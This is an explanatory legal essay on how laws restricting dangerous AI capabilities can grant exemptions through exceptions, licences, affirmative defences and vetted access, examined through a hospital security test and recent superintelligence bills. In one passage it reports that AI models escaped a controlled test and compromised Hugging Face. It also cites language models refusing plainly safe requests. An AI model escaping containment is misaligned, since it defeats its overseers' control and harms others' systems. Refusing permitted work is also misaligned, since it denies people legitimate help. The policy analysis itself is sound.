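# Exemptions and certification in laws that restrict dangerous AI capabilities

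## How a law can forbid something and still allow it

An exemption is any legal route by which a person or company may do what the law generally forbids. Pharmacists dispense morphine and quarries store explosives under such exemptions. Legislatures face the same drafting problem when they restrict dangerous AI capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A general prohibition forbids a whole class of systems or acts unless the law provides otherwise. Some people will still have to study the dangerous system, defend against it or use it legitimately, so the law has to set the terms on which they may do so and say who decides whether they qualify.

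Suppose a legislature forbids AI systems that can break into computer networks without human direction. A hospital asks a security firm to find the weaknesses in its network before criminals do, and the firm wants to use such a system. The law could allow this in four ways: an exception in the ban, a licence or certificate, an affirmative defence, or access limited to vetted users. Whether the firm needs any of them depends on exactly what the legislature has forbidden.

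### Capability, system, act and purpose

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits an act, "unauthorised access or modification" of computer material. The hospital has authorised the firm, so the firm needs no exemption while its test stays inside the hospital's own systems. But Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* explains that legitimate researchers sometimes need covert access to systems, and that the offence may then apply to them too.

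A law can also ban an act only when done for a certain purpose, such as breaking in with intent to steal or extort. This ban again does not cover the firm. However, prosecutors have to prove intent, and when an AI system picks its own targets, the person who started it may not have had those targets in mind.

A ban on a system applies to a class of product, such as software built for intrusion. This works best where the product has one use. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in photographs, and think it would be better if such systems did not exist. A ban on intrusion software would cover the firm's tool if it was built for intrusion, but not if it was a general-purpose model that did the same job.

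A ban on a capability covers any system that can do the forbidden thing, whatever its maker intended. Under such a ban, the firm breaks the law by having the system, even if the hospital consents and the firm has not yet accessed the network.

The choice matters more for AI than for most goods, because the same model can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a question about the best ways to hack a network could come from an attacker or from a professional looking for weaknesses, and that the developer often lacks the context to tell which. They also describe a 2021 case in which two researchers took MegaSyn, a molecule generator for drug discovery that normally penalises toxicity, reversed that setting and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It produced over 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of known chemical weapons.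 Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds with it.

Anderljung and Hazell warn that the uses of large models are hard to foresee and that no assessment before release will be complete. A developer may therefore discover after training that its model is forbidden. To find out, it may have to make the model attempt break-ins, so a capability ban with no exemption for testing could forbid the test that shows whether the ban applies.

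Curl and Rozenshtein argue that preventing an act is worth more than only forbidding it when the harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for a remedy. An attack on critical infrastructure is one of their examples of harm that arrives too fast. Preventive laws can also restrict harmless conduct, and exemptions are the usual way to permit it.

### The four routes

An exception is an exemption written into the rule itself, and it applies without official approval. For example, a ban might not cover systems used to test a network with the owner's written consent. A firm could then start work as soon as it had that consent. Because nobody checks beforehand, the exception is quick and cheap for the firm to use, but a fraudster with a forged consent letter can claim it just as easily.

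A licence is permission to act that an authority grants in advance, usually with conditions. British export control works this way: according to Mondaq's *MI5 Warning*, transferring controlled technology without the necessary authorisation can be a crime, depending on the technology, destination, end-user and end-use. A certificate is a formal statement that a system, use or organisation meets set conditions. It doesn't permit anything by itself, but the law makes permission or protection depend on it. For example, an agency might license the hospital test because a laboratory has certified that the system stays within the network addresses its operator sets. The certifier is whoever issues the certificate, and could be a public body, a private body, an AI system or the developer itself. When it is the developer, lawyers call this self-certification.

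*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a scheme of licences and certificates in which companies must demonstrate that an AI product is safe before they may market it. The paper discusses the scheme partly as a check that superintelligent systems would have to pass. The scheme is modelled partly on American aviation, where a type certificate approves an aircraft's design and a production certificate approves the manufacture of duplicates. This approach fits software badly because copying a model costs almost nothing, and a hospital would care less about the approved design than about what a particular firm does with its copy.

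An affirmative defence lets the accused avoid liability for a forbidden act by proving certain facts. The firm would run its test first and, if a prosecutor charged it, prove in court that the hospital had agreed and that the test met the defence's other terms. Until then, the firm has only an argument it could make at trial, which protects it less than permission would. Computer Weekly reports that police came to the front door of Simon Whittaker, a Belfast security consultant, after someone wrongly linked his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack, and a defence that applies only at trial would not have prevented that visit.

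Humanitarian organisations have raised a similar complaint about the UK's National Security (State Threats) Bill, which went to Parliament on 9 June 2026 and has since become an Act. The law makes it a crime to assist certain designated bodies. In its guidance, the government pointed to the bill's defences as protection for legitimate work. According to Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), critics replied that aid groups needed an express exemption and that relying on the defences could still obstruct or halt their work.

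A safe harbour protects those who followed a specified course of conduct from some or all liability. It leaves less to judgement than an ordinary defence does. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the British hacking law, proposes a defence under which a court would consider, among other things, whether the benefits of the activity outweighed the harms. Portugal's 2025 law comes closer to a checklist. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) lists conditions under which the law leaves good-faith security work unpunished: researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, install no malware, and delete any data within ten days of the fix. A firm can check its plans against these conditions before it starts, without having to predict how a judge will weigh benefit against harm.

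A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the court must draw unless the other side produces enough evidence against it. A statute could presume that a test was lawful if the firm held a valid certificate, and the prosecutor would then have to show otherwise. It could also presume a criminal purpose from possession of the system alone, and the firm would then have to produce evidence that its purpose was lawful.

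Under vetted access, a provider releases a capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The firm applies to the provider, proves its identity and produces the hospital's request. Anderljung and Hazell describe such checks alongside an approval process for researchers who need outputs that a filter would normally block, such as toxic compounds for work on countermeasures. Vetted access depends on the provider keeping control of the model, since users with a full copy can often remove the safeguards. A provider's approval makes a use legal only if the statute gives it that effect, for example by permitting providers to supply the capability to vetted users alone.

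Drafters can combine these devices, as in the British government's plan for security researchers. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, whose sources had been briefed on the plan in May 2026, it would create a statutory defence open only to British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to do the work personally and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. The plan did not address AI agents. The hospital's firm would probably not qualify, because its system goes beyond scanning to break in, and because no accredited person conducts the test. The Home Office said that it was still refining the proposal.

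### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact, and it determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Key facts checklists*, a summary of English law, distinguishes this duty, called the legal burden, from the evidential burden, which is only the duty to bring enough evidence to raise an issue at trial. A prosecutor who bears the legal burden must prove the fact beyond reasonable doubt, while an accused who bears it must show that the fact is more likely than not.

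Under Australia's federal criminal code, an accused who relies on an exception or exemption normally bears only an evidential burden, which means pointing to evidence that suggests "a reasonable possibility" that it applies. *13.3 Evidential burden of proof*, from the Attorney-General's Department's guide to the code, says this evidence can come from the prosecution's case. The prosecution must then disprove the exemption beyond reasonable doubt. *13.4 Legal burden of proof*, also from the department, says the accused bears the full legal burden only where the statute expressly says that the burden is a legal one, requires the accused to prove the matter, or presumes it "unless the contrary is proved".

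Suppose the only record of the hospital's consent is a vaguely worded email from a manager who has since left. If the firm has only an evidential burden, the email is probably enough, and the prosecutor must then prove that the hospital did not consent. If the firm has the legal burden, it must persuade the court that the hospital more likely than not consented, and the email may not be enough.

A law can also make the absence of consent part of the offence, in which case the firm need not raise anything. The Australian guide cites *DPP v United Telecasters*, a case on televised cigarette advertising. The statute excused accidental or incidental appearances of such advertising. The High Court treated this excuse as part of the obligation itself, so the prosecution had to prove from the outset that the excuse did not apply.

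The US Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in April 2025 in *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, a civil case about pension plans. The statute bans dealings between a plan and its insiders, then lists more than twenty exemptions in a separate section. The Court held that these exemptions are affirmative defences, which the defendant must plead and prove, as Mann explains in *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation*. Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case* notes that the ban's opening words, "except as provided in" the later section, did not change this. Justice Sotomayor reasoned that a claimant could not sensibly disprove every exemption in every case. She conceded that a claimant could now start a suit with very little, which she called a serious concern.

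*Cunningham* does not govern criminal trials, but its reasoning would suit an AI ban with a long list of exemptions, because the firm has the contract and the system's logs and the prosecutor starts with neither. The argument for the Australian default is that a tester who acted honestly should not go to prison for keeping poor records. A legislature can choose either rule, but it should do so expressly, because a court will otherwise infer the answer from the clause's position in the statute.

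The table compares the four routes as they would usually work for the hospital's firm.

| Route | When is the question decided? | Who decides? | Who must prove what? | If nobody decides, or the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Before the test, on the firm's own reading; again at trial if a case follows | The firm, then a court | Depends on the drafting; often the firm points to some evidence and the prosecutor must disprove the exception | The firm may proceed; at trial, doubt favours the firm if the prosecutor has the legal burden |
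| Licence or certificate | Before the test | A public authority, perhaps relying on a certifier | The firm shows that it meets the conditions | No permission, unless the statute treats silence as approval |
| Affirmative defence | After the test, once someone brings a case | A court | The prosecutor proves the forbidden act; the firm proves the defence | The defence fails and the firm is liable |
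| Vetted access | Before the firm gets the capability, with possible review during use | Usually the provider, under any rules the law sets | The firm shows its identity and purpose | No access |

### Two ways to get it wrong

Any exemption can let a dangerous use through, as when a criminal group passes itself off as the hospital's contractor. It can also block a safe one, so that the real contractor never gets to run the test. Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between the two the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and write it as a product of two ratios:

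Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

A larger product makes a stronger case for a restriction. An exemption changes the Targetedness Ratio by allowing uses such as hospital tests, and it improves the law only if it does not also exempt too many attackers. A legislature might still accept many blocked tests because of the Value Ratio. Even if misuse is rare, one successful attack could do more harm than a great many tests do good.

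The blocking error is easy to overlook because no victim can point to the law as the cause. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research in which language models refused plainly safe requests that merely touched on a sensitive subject. In Britain, around 300 people hold the accreditation that the government's plan would require, according to The Record's sources. That is about 0.4% of the country's cyber security workforce of nearly 70,000. The government worries that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover. Industry bodies answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. These bodies have an interest in the outcome, and a lack of reports is thin evidence, but the government should still have to explain what the narrower rule would prevent. Blocking can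 also weaken security, because a hospital that cannot get its network tested keeps whatever vulnerabilities it has, and the people most likely to look for them are attackers working without a licence.

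## What a ban covers and what it leaves out

Nobody can judge whether an exception is too wide or too narrow until the definition it applies to is clear. Permission for authorised security testing would be a large concession in a law against breaking into computers, but it would change almost nothing in a law against very large training runs, because security testers rarely train very large models. Two bills introduced in September 2026, one in Britain and one in the United States, would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning roughly AI that people could no longer control. They define it so differently that the hospital's security firm would need a different exception under each.

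### The British definition

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, had drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and that the government called a ban the wrong approach. Ministers are still "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon,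 While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the due date for the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft written before the bill was introduced, sets out the scheme in full. Pinsent Masons quotes the introduced bill's central definition with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". That difference is trivial, but other clauses may also have changed, so conclusions drawn from the draft apply to the introduced bill only where the wording is the same.

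Section 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must come from the system's ability to get round, displace or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition contains no measure of intelligence. It excludes a program that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot harm the state, and it might include a narrow hacking program that could disable every police control room in the country.

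The draft doesn't specify whether "can" refers to what a system can do in its current setting or what it could do if someone else controlled it. A model on a sealed computer with no network connection cannot disable anything, but it might once someone connects it. If a court judged the system in its current setting, sealing it off would take it outside the ban, which would give careful laboratories an exemption that the draft doesn't state. If the court judged what the system could do under someone else's control, containment would make no difference.

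Sobel and ControlAI also support an amendment to give Britain an AI "kill switch", which has a narrower definition. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it covers systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The definition joins these conditions with "and", so a hacking program that disables the police but always obeys its operator would be outside the amendment but possibly inside section 3.

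### Precursors

Few existing systems could plausibly disable the army, so in practice the draft mainly restricts AI through its rules on "precursors", which are warning signs of superintelligence or steps towards it. Under section 5, the Home Secretary must list four "precursor skills" in regulations: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology. The first is the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to systems, networks or digital infrastructure.

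A system has any of the four skills only if it can exercise that skill "independently", meaning that people play only a token part, merely supply resources or carry out the system's instructions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter. The test is what the system could do alone, even if its owner never uses it that way. If a firm has an operator approve every step, its system still has the attack skill if it could have continued without the operator. To fall outside the definition, the system would have to be technically unable to act without approval, and even that might not be enough if a small software change would remove the block.

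Human approval counts for more under section 6, which deals with "precursor accelerants", technical goals whose achievement would make superintelligence much more likely. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research as one. Automated AI research covers enabling AI systems with "material autonomy" to do a substantial part of AI research, from choosing hypotheses and training models to designing specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory can therefore stay outside section 6 by having someone sign off each stage, even if the system could do the work without this approval. Section 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but section 6 has no such words, so having a researcher approve machine-written plans without reading them might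 be enough to keep the project legal.

Of the four skills, only manipulation has a true exception in its definition. It covers persuading people into seriously harmful actions, but not expression or conduct protected by Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on free expression. The finance skill has no minimum amount, so an adaptive trading program arguably has it. The technology skill includes designing chemical weapons independently, so MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that produced toxins after two researchers reversed one setting, arguably has it even when it is designing medicines. Section 5 also requires that greater proficiency be a reasonable sign of closeness to superintelligence, which gives a court grounds to exclude the trading program. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the same section obliges the Home Secretary to list all four skills.

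The offences rest on these definitions.

| Section | Forbidden conduct | State of mind | Room for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Developing a superintelligence system or facilitating its development, which includes work designed to improve a precursor skill materially and work on an accelerant | Intention, or reckless disregard of the risk | None for a beneficial purpose |
| 9 | Deploying or operating a superintelligence system | Intention | None |
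| 13 | Failing to take prescribed precautions against improving precursor skills when developing AI | None stated | "Reasonable excuse", and whatever the regulations leave out |
| 14 | Working on an accelerant | Intention | Human approval before each material stage, through the definition in section 6 |

An individual who commits an offence in section 7 or 9 faces up to life in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Section 18 extends the same penalties to accelerants.

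Much of this would have no effect at first, because a skill or accelerant counts only once regulations describe it. Section 14 would forbid nothing until the Home Secretary made those regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for them, although the Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent. The draft also contains errors that matter in a criminal statute. For example, the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to section 13(7), which requires the minister to review the rules, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence.

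### The hospital's tester

Unlike a pure capability ban, ControlAI's draft does not make possession an offence. If the firm buys an intrusion system and runs it on the hospital's network, the main question is whether the system meets section 3. Being able to break into a hospital is not enough, since hospitals are not on the list of authorities. But section 3 concerns everything the system can do. A program good enough to defeat a well-defended hospital might also be able to shut down a police force's communications, and the firm may have no safe way to find out whether it can.

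Improving the system is much riskier for the firm. Section 7(2) treats any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as facilitating the development of superintelligence. Suppose the firm trains its system on the results of last month's tests so that it breaks into networks more reliably. On a plain reading, that is an offence, even if the firm has no interest in superintelligence and its system is far from it. The hospital's consent doesn't help, because it covers the break-in and the offence is the training. Nor does the firm's protective purpose, because section 7(3) rules out intended benefit as a defence.

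The firm could dispute the meaning of "material". Section 13 explains the word as what an expert in evaluating AI would consider a meaningful increase, but only for the purposes of that section. A court applying section 7 could therefore set a higher bar and excuse routine tuning, but that possibility gives little protection to someone facing a life sentence.

Supporters of the ban could reply that the draft is meant to work this way, because an improved intrusion model is equally dangerous whoever paid for the improvement, and an exception for security firms would let the capability keep growing. This is a serious argument, but the draft does not follow it consistently. Its offences cover only activities carried out in the United Kingdom, and it restricts building such systems far more than using them. A British firm could probably buy and run a better intrusion system from abroad but could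 not legally build the same one at home, and criminals abroad could go on improving theirs.

Section 13 does more to prevent over-blocking. Before making the rules on precautions, the Home Secretary must give Parliament evidence that they restrict no more than the identified threats require, and the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk. Ministers could use this to spare a small security firm from expensive filtering of its training data, but not to authorise anything section 7 forbids.

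### The inspector at the keyboard

Section 25(5) of the draft lets an inspector demand access to any AI system and "operate, test and interact with the system". Suppose an inspector runs a company's model to find out whether it could disable police communications, and it can. The inspector has then operated a superintelligence system. Section 9 forbids this, with no exception for testing, and under section 11 the prohibition binds the Crown, so the inspector cannot claim immunity as a servant of the state.

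A court would probably acquit the inspector, because judges read a statute as a whole and are reluctant to find that one section criminalizes what another expressly allows. The inspector could also argue that section 9 requires intention, and that nobody intends to operate a superintelligence system before knowing that it is one.

Both arguments have limits. The power in section 25 applies to "any AI system", so a court could uphold both provisions by letting inspectors run every system except the forbidden kind. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of inspection, but the wording allows it. The argument that inspectors don't know what they are running holds only until the first alarming result, because an inspector who repeats the test to confirm that result knows what the system probably is.

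People who test models without an inspector's powers are in an even weaker position. Company staff who run a new model to check whether it is legal cannot rely on section 25, and neither can government scientists who examine a model at its developer's invitation. Both groups have only the argument from ignorance. The draft lets a court keep a convicted developer's model as evidence instead of destroying it, but does not also give permission to run it.

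A short exception to section 9 would resolve the inspector's case. It could exempt operating a system under section 25(5) in an environment that the Home Secretary has approved. Requiring an approved environment is necessary because tests can themselves cause harm. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* describes how OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An exception for "testing" in any environment would also cover such an escape.

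The Crown clauses also apply to the armed forces and the intelligence services. Neither the superintelligence offences nor the precursor offences have an exception for defence, so a government agency that improved an autonomous intrusion tool would be in the same position as the hospital's firm. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, describes a more permissive aim for the United States, where the organisation's draft would let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. The British draft would allow defence work only if it involved none of the four precursor skills, which would rule out much of what military cyber units do.

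### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with a different definition of superintelligence. The summary issued with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The release on the bill's introduction, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

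The change from matching to exceeding narrows what a ban would cover. A general assistant that drafts contracts, translates and writes software about as well as a competent professional could arguably meet the September summary's definition, so a ban based on it might have covered products already on sale. Such a law would need many exceptions to let ordinary business continue. The later wording needs fewer, but it is still vague about whose performance sets the standard. A system could exceed the average person in most fields while falling short of a specialist in every one of them.

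The British draft avoids this problem because it never compares the system with a person. But its precursor rules are too broad and cover programs that no one would call superintelligent.

The two schemes also prohibit different acts. According to the release, the American ban forbids anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligence but does not mention operating it. An official who runs a captured system in a laboratory to study it has probably done neither, so an American inspector may not need the exception that a British one does. The sponsors also give a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence the job of monitoring advanced systems and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, which implies that officials may handle such systems.

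The sponsors have published the full text. Their summary and release mention no exception for research, security testing or defence, but summaries often leave out such clauses, so the omission is only weak evidence that the bill has none. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until the new department had set safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that both are in committee. Landes also reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a figure that appears in neither the summary nor the release.

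The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the release gives "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as an example. Casar added that the bill would immediately halt certain other capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. The cyberattack example matters most to the hospital's firm, because a model uses the same skill to break into a network with or without permission. Removing that skill would ruin the firm's tool for lawful work. Unless the full text has an exception, the firm would have to hope that the department interpreted "unauthorized" in a way that allowed the tool.

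### Exceptions by purpose

The best-known model for an exception based on purpose is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1993. Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, except when intended for purposes the treaty does not prohibit. These include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

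This puts the exception inside the definition, which has two advantages. The treaty covers poisons invented after it was written, since any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it has a permitted purpose. And a state that lies about its purpose still has to justify the amount it holds. A defence laboratory could plausibly need a few grams of a nerve agent to check its detectors, but not several tonnes. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, the treaty also limits each state's total holdings for permitted purposes to one tonne.

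A legislature could copy the formula for AI by forbidding systems that can break into networks, except where the owner intends them for authorised testing and their type and quantity fit that purpose. But quantity shows very little about a model's purpose, because the hospital's firm and a criminal group each need only one copy, and one file can become a thousand after the inspector has left. Type is no better guide, because the tester's system and the attacker's may be identical. The exception therefore depends on stated intention, which is the easiest part of the chemical test to fake. This is a strong argument that purpose exceptions protect less well in AI than in chemistry.

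Defenders of the approach can reply that a model is easy to copy, but each running copy needs chips and electricity. Someone usually rents out the chips and keeps accounts, and those records can partly do for AI what weighing a stockpile does for chemicals. ControlAI's draft already requires the Home Secretary to designate computing power as a "precursor resource", and regulated suppliers to record who receives it, how much they receive and, as far as the supplier knows, what they want it for. If a firm claims to be testing one hospital for a fortnight but rents enough chips to run thousands of copies of its system, the amount does not fit the stated purpose.

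Deployment records can show more. A log of the network addresses that a system contacted can be checked against the addresses in the hospital's consent letter, whereas a drum of chemicals has no comparable record of where its contents went. A purpose exception might therefore be easier to check for a model that stays on a supplier's servers than for chemicals, provided that somebody other than the firm keeps the log.

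The reply fails for small jobs and private machines. MegaSyn generated its toxins on a 2015 laptop, so records of rented computing power would have shown nothing unusual. An attacker who needs to break into only one important network may also use very little computing power. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary would have to give priority to suppliers with a large national share. This is sensible for finding big projects, but it leaves out a firm with its own modest cluster. Computing records suit harms that require scale, such as attacks on thousands of networks at once, but are a poor substitute for quantity where a single use is enough to cause the harm.

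A legislature that wants a purpose exception should therefore limit it to systems whose use leaves a record outside the user's control. Anyone running a copy on private hardware would need permission on some other basis. That would burden honest researchers who work alone, and whether the burden is worth it depends on how much harm one undetected copy could do.

### Exceptions by kind of system

Drafters can avoid questions of intention by basing the exception on the system itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, did this in its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and that limit. Its technical body could authorise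 larger runs for AI built for particular applications, in fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

A threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the chips and time used. Nobody has to guess the company's intentions or wait to see what the model can do. MIRI's limit is a tenth of the figure Landes gives for the American pause, so some models that the American bill did not cover would need the treaty body's approval.

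But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high in a few years. Adapting an existing model for intrusion also usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. The hospital's firm could therefore make its system far better at breaking into networks without approaching MIRI's limits, although the same work would be an offence under section 7 of the British draft.

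The carve-out for particular applications also has to be written with care. Specialised AI is often safer than general AI because it cannot turn to other tasks, but not when the speciality itself is dangerous. A program trained only to find and exploit weaknesses in networks is as application-specific as one that reads X-rays. MegaSyn was specialised too. In MIRI's version, a body approves the fields it considers safe, so being narrow isn't enough to qualify. This makes the carve-out closer to a licence than a true exception.

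### Exceptions by authorisation

The remaining method is to ask whether the target's owner agreed. American states have tried several versions in their laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. These laws require large developers to publish safety plans and assess catastrophic risks, but they are not bans. Their definitions determine which risks a developer has to plan for. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) compares ten measures across seven states as they stood on 24 August 2026. The publisher, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers, acknowledges that none of the measures regulates researchers or makes them liable for anything.

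Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506, both still bills, include a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That description doesn't distinguish a criminal from a tester with a signed contract. Laws in California, Illinois and New York focus instead on a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A tester who directs each step is clearly outside that wording, but the hospital's firm may not be, because its system chooses its own route through the network while the staff wait for the report.

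Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 shares the oversight formula but adds a condition about authorisation that the others lack. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that corrupts a system or its data or makes them unavailable. The hospital's consent therefore takes the test outside the definition, however little supervision the system has. If the system moves from the hospital's network into a supplier's, it exceeds the authorisation and the definition applies again. The definition arguably doesn't cover an intruder who copies patient records but leaves them intact and available.

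In practice, all these definitions apply only to disasters. The California group of laws sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and the Michigan and Illinois bills set it at more than 100 casualties or the same amount of damage. An ordinary hospital test comes nowhere near these thresholds. disclose.io argues that the definitions can still affect testers indirectly, because a developer with a legal duty to plan for cyberattacks has another reason to block any request that looks like hacking and no reason to check whether the user has permission. disclose.io labels this an inference, which is fair, since developers were already refusing such requests before the laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models' safeguards blocked its staff, who turned to a model they could run themselves.

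The publisher proposes that other states copy Connecticut's wording and that each law specify that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. The second change would protect developers that allow such research without requiring them to allow it.

Connecticut's solution does not transfer easily to a ban on capabilities. The British draft also mentions authorisation, defining its attack skill as the ability to gain "unauthorised access", but there the word protects nobody. In Connecticut the word describes an event, which either had the owner's permission or did not, whereas the British draft uses it to describe what a system is able to do. A system that can enter a network with permission can almost always enter the same network without it.

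To protect the hospital's firm, Parliament would have to make the exception apply to the conduct that section 7 forbids. It could allow a developer to improve an intrusion system for tests that the owners of the target networks have authorised in writing. The hospital's consent would end with the test, but the improved model would still exist, so the exception would also have to specify who may keep the model afterwards, who may run it and on whose networks.

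## Permission in advance: licences and certificates

A licence can specify for each test who may keep an intrusion system, who may run it and on whose networks. The firm testing the hospital's network has to wait for the authority's decision, and the statute's wording determines how long it waits and how much discretion the official has.

### A clause for the hospital test

A short licensing clause for the hospital's test could read as follows. The figures are only illustrative.

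> (1) The Authority may license an operator to hold and run a named version of an AI system, at a named site, to test the security of listed networks.
>
> (2) The Authority must grant the licence if the applicant shows that the owner of each listed network consents in writing, that the system contacts other networks in fewer than one run in 1,000, and that the operator can stop it within one minute.
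>
> (3) The applicant must submit a certificate from an approved laboratory on how often the system contacts other networks. The certificate must be less than 90 days old and must report every test run, including failures and rule-breaking. A laboratory does not break the ban by holding or running the system for this purpose.
>
> (4) An independent body must hold a log of every network address that the system contacts. The operator must report any contact with an unlisted network within 24 hours.
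>
> (5) The licence expires after 30 days. The operator must then delete the system or put it in storage that the Authority can inspect.
>
> (6) The licence lapses if the operator changes the model, gives it new tools or moves it to another site, unless the licence allows the change.
>
> (7) The Authority may suspend the licence at once if it reasonably suspects a breach, and must restore or revoke it within 14 days.
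>
> (8) The Authority must decide an application within 21 days. If it does not, the application counts as refused.
>
> (9) An applicant or operator may appeal against a refusal, suspension or revocation. The Authority must then justify its decision, and the court must rule within 14 days.

Paragraph 1 ties the permission to a model, a use, an operator and a site, because a licence tied to only one of these would allow too much. A licence for the model would protect anyone who had a copy. A licence for the operator would cover any system it later bought, and a licence for the use would let anyone do the same job with a less reliable system.

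A legislature that worries about such systems existing at all would license the training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a path on which companies first notify the government of their largest training runs, then submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually need a regulator's approval for the run, as they would for a rocket launch. They would need a second approval before release. The regulator would have to license a training run based on a forecast, because a laboratory could not yet examine the finished system, as it can before the hospital receives its licence.

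The certificate in paragraph 3 shows whether the system stays where the operator sends it. It cannot show that the system is harmless, because the system is built to break into networks. The limit of one run in 1,000 determines how much testing the laboratory must do. A system that strayed exactly that often would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without straying (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05), so 3,000 clean runs give the laboratory roughly 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. A limit of one in a million would take about three million clean runs, which few firms could pay for. All of this assumes that the system behaves in the hospital as it did in the laboratory.

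The laboratory must report every run because an applicant could otherwise keep testing and submit only the best series. The last sentence of paragraph 3 gives the laboratory the protection that ControlAI's British draft does not give its inspectors. A legislature could also accept the developer's own statement instead of using a laboratory, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would partly have done.

To revoke a licence, the authority has to notice a problem and act on it. A licence that expires ends even if the authority is short of staff or has lost interest, and the firm must apply again. The automatic lapse in paragraph 6 is the harshest of the three devices, because an operator could lose its protection without any official telling it. For that reason, the clause covers only the operator's own actions. A firm that rents a model does not commit a crime just because the supplier updates it,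 although a fuller clause would require the firm to stop using the model once it learned of the update.

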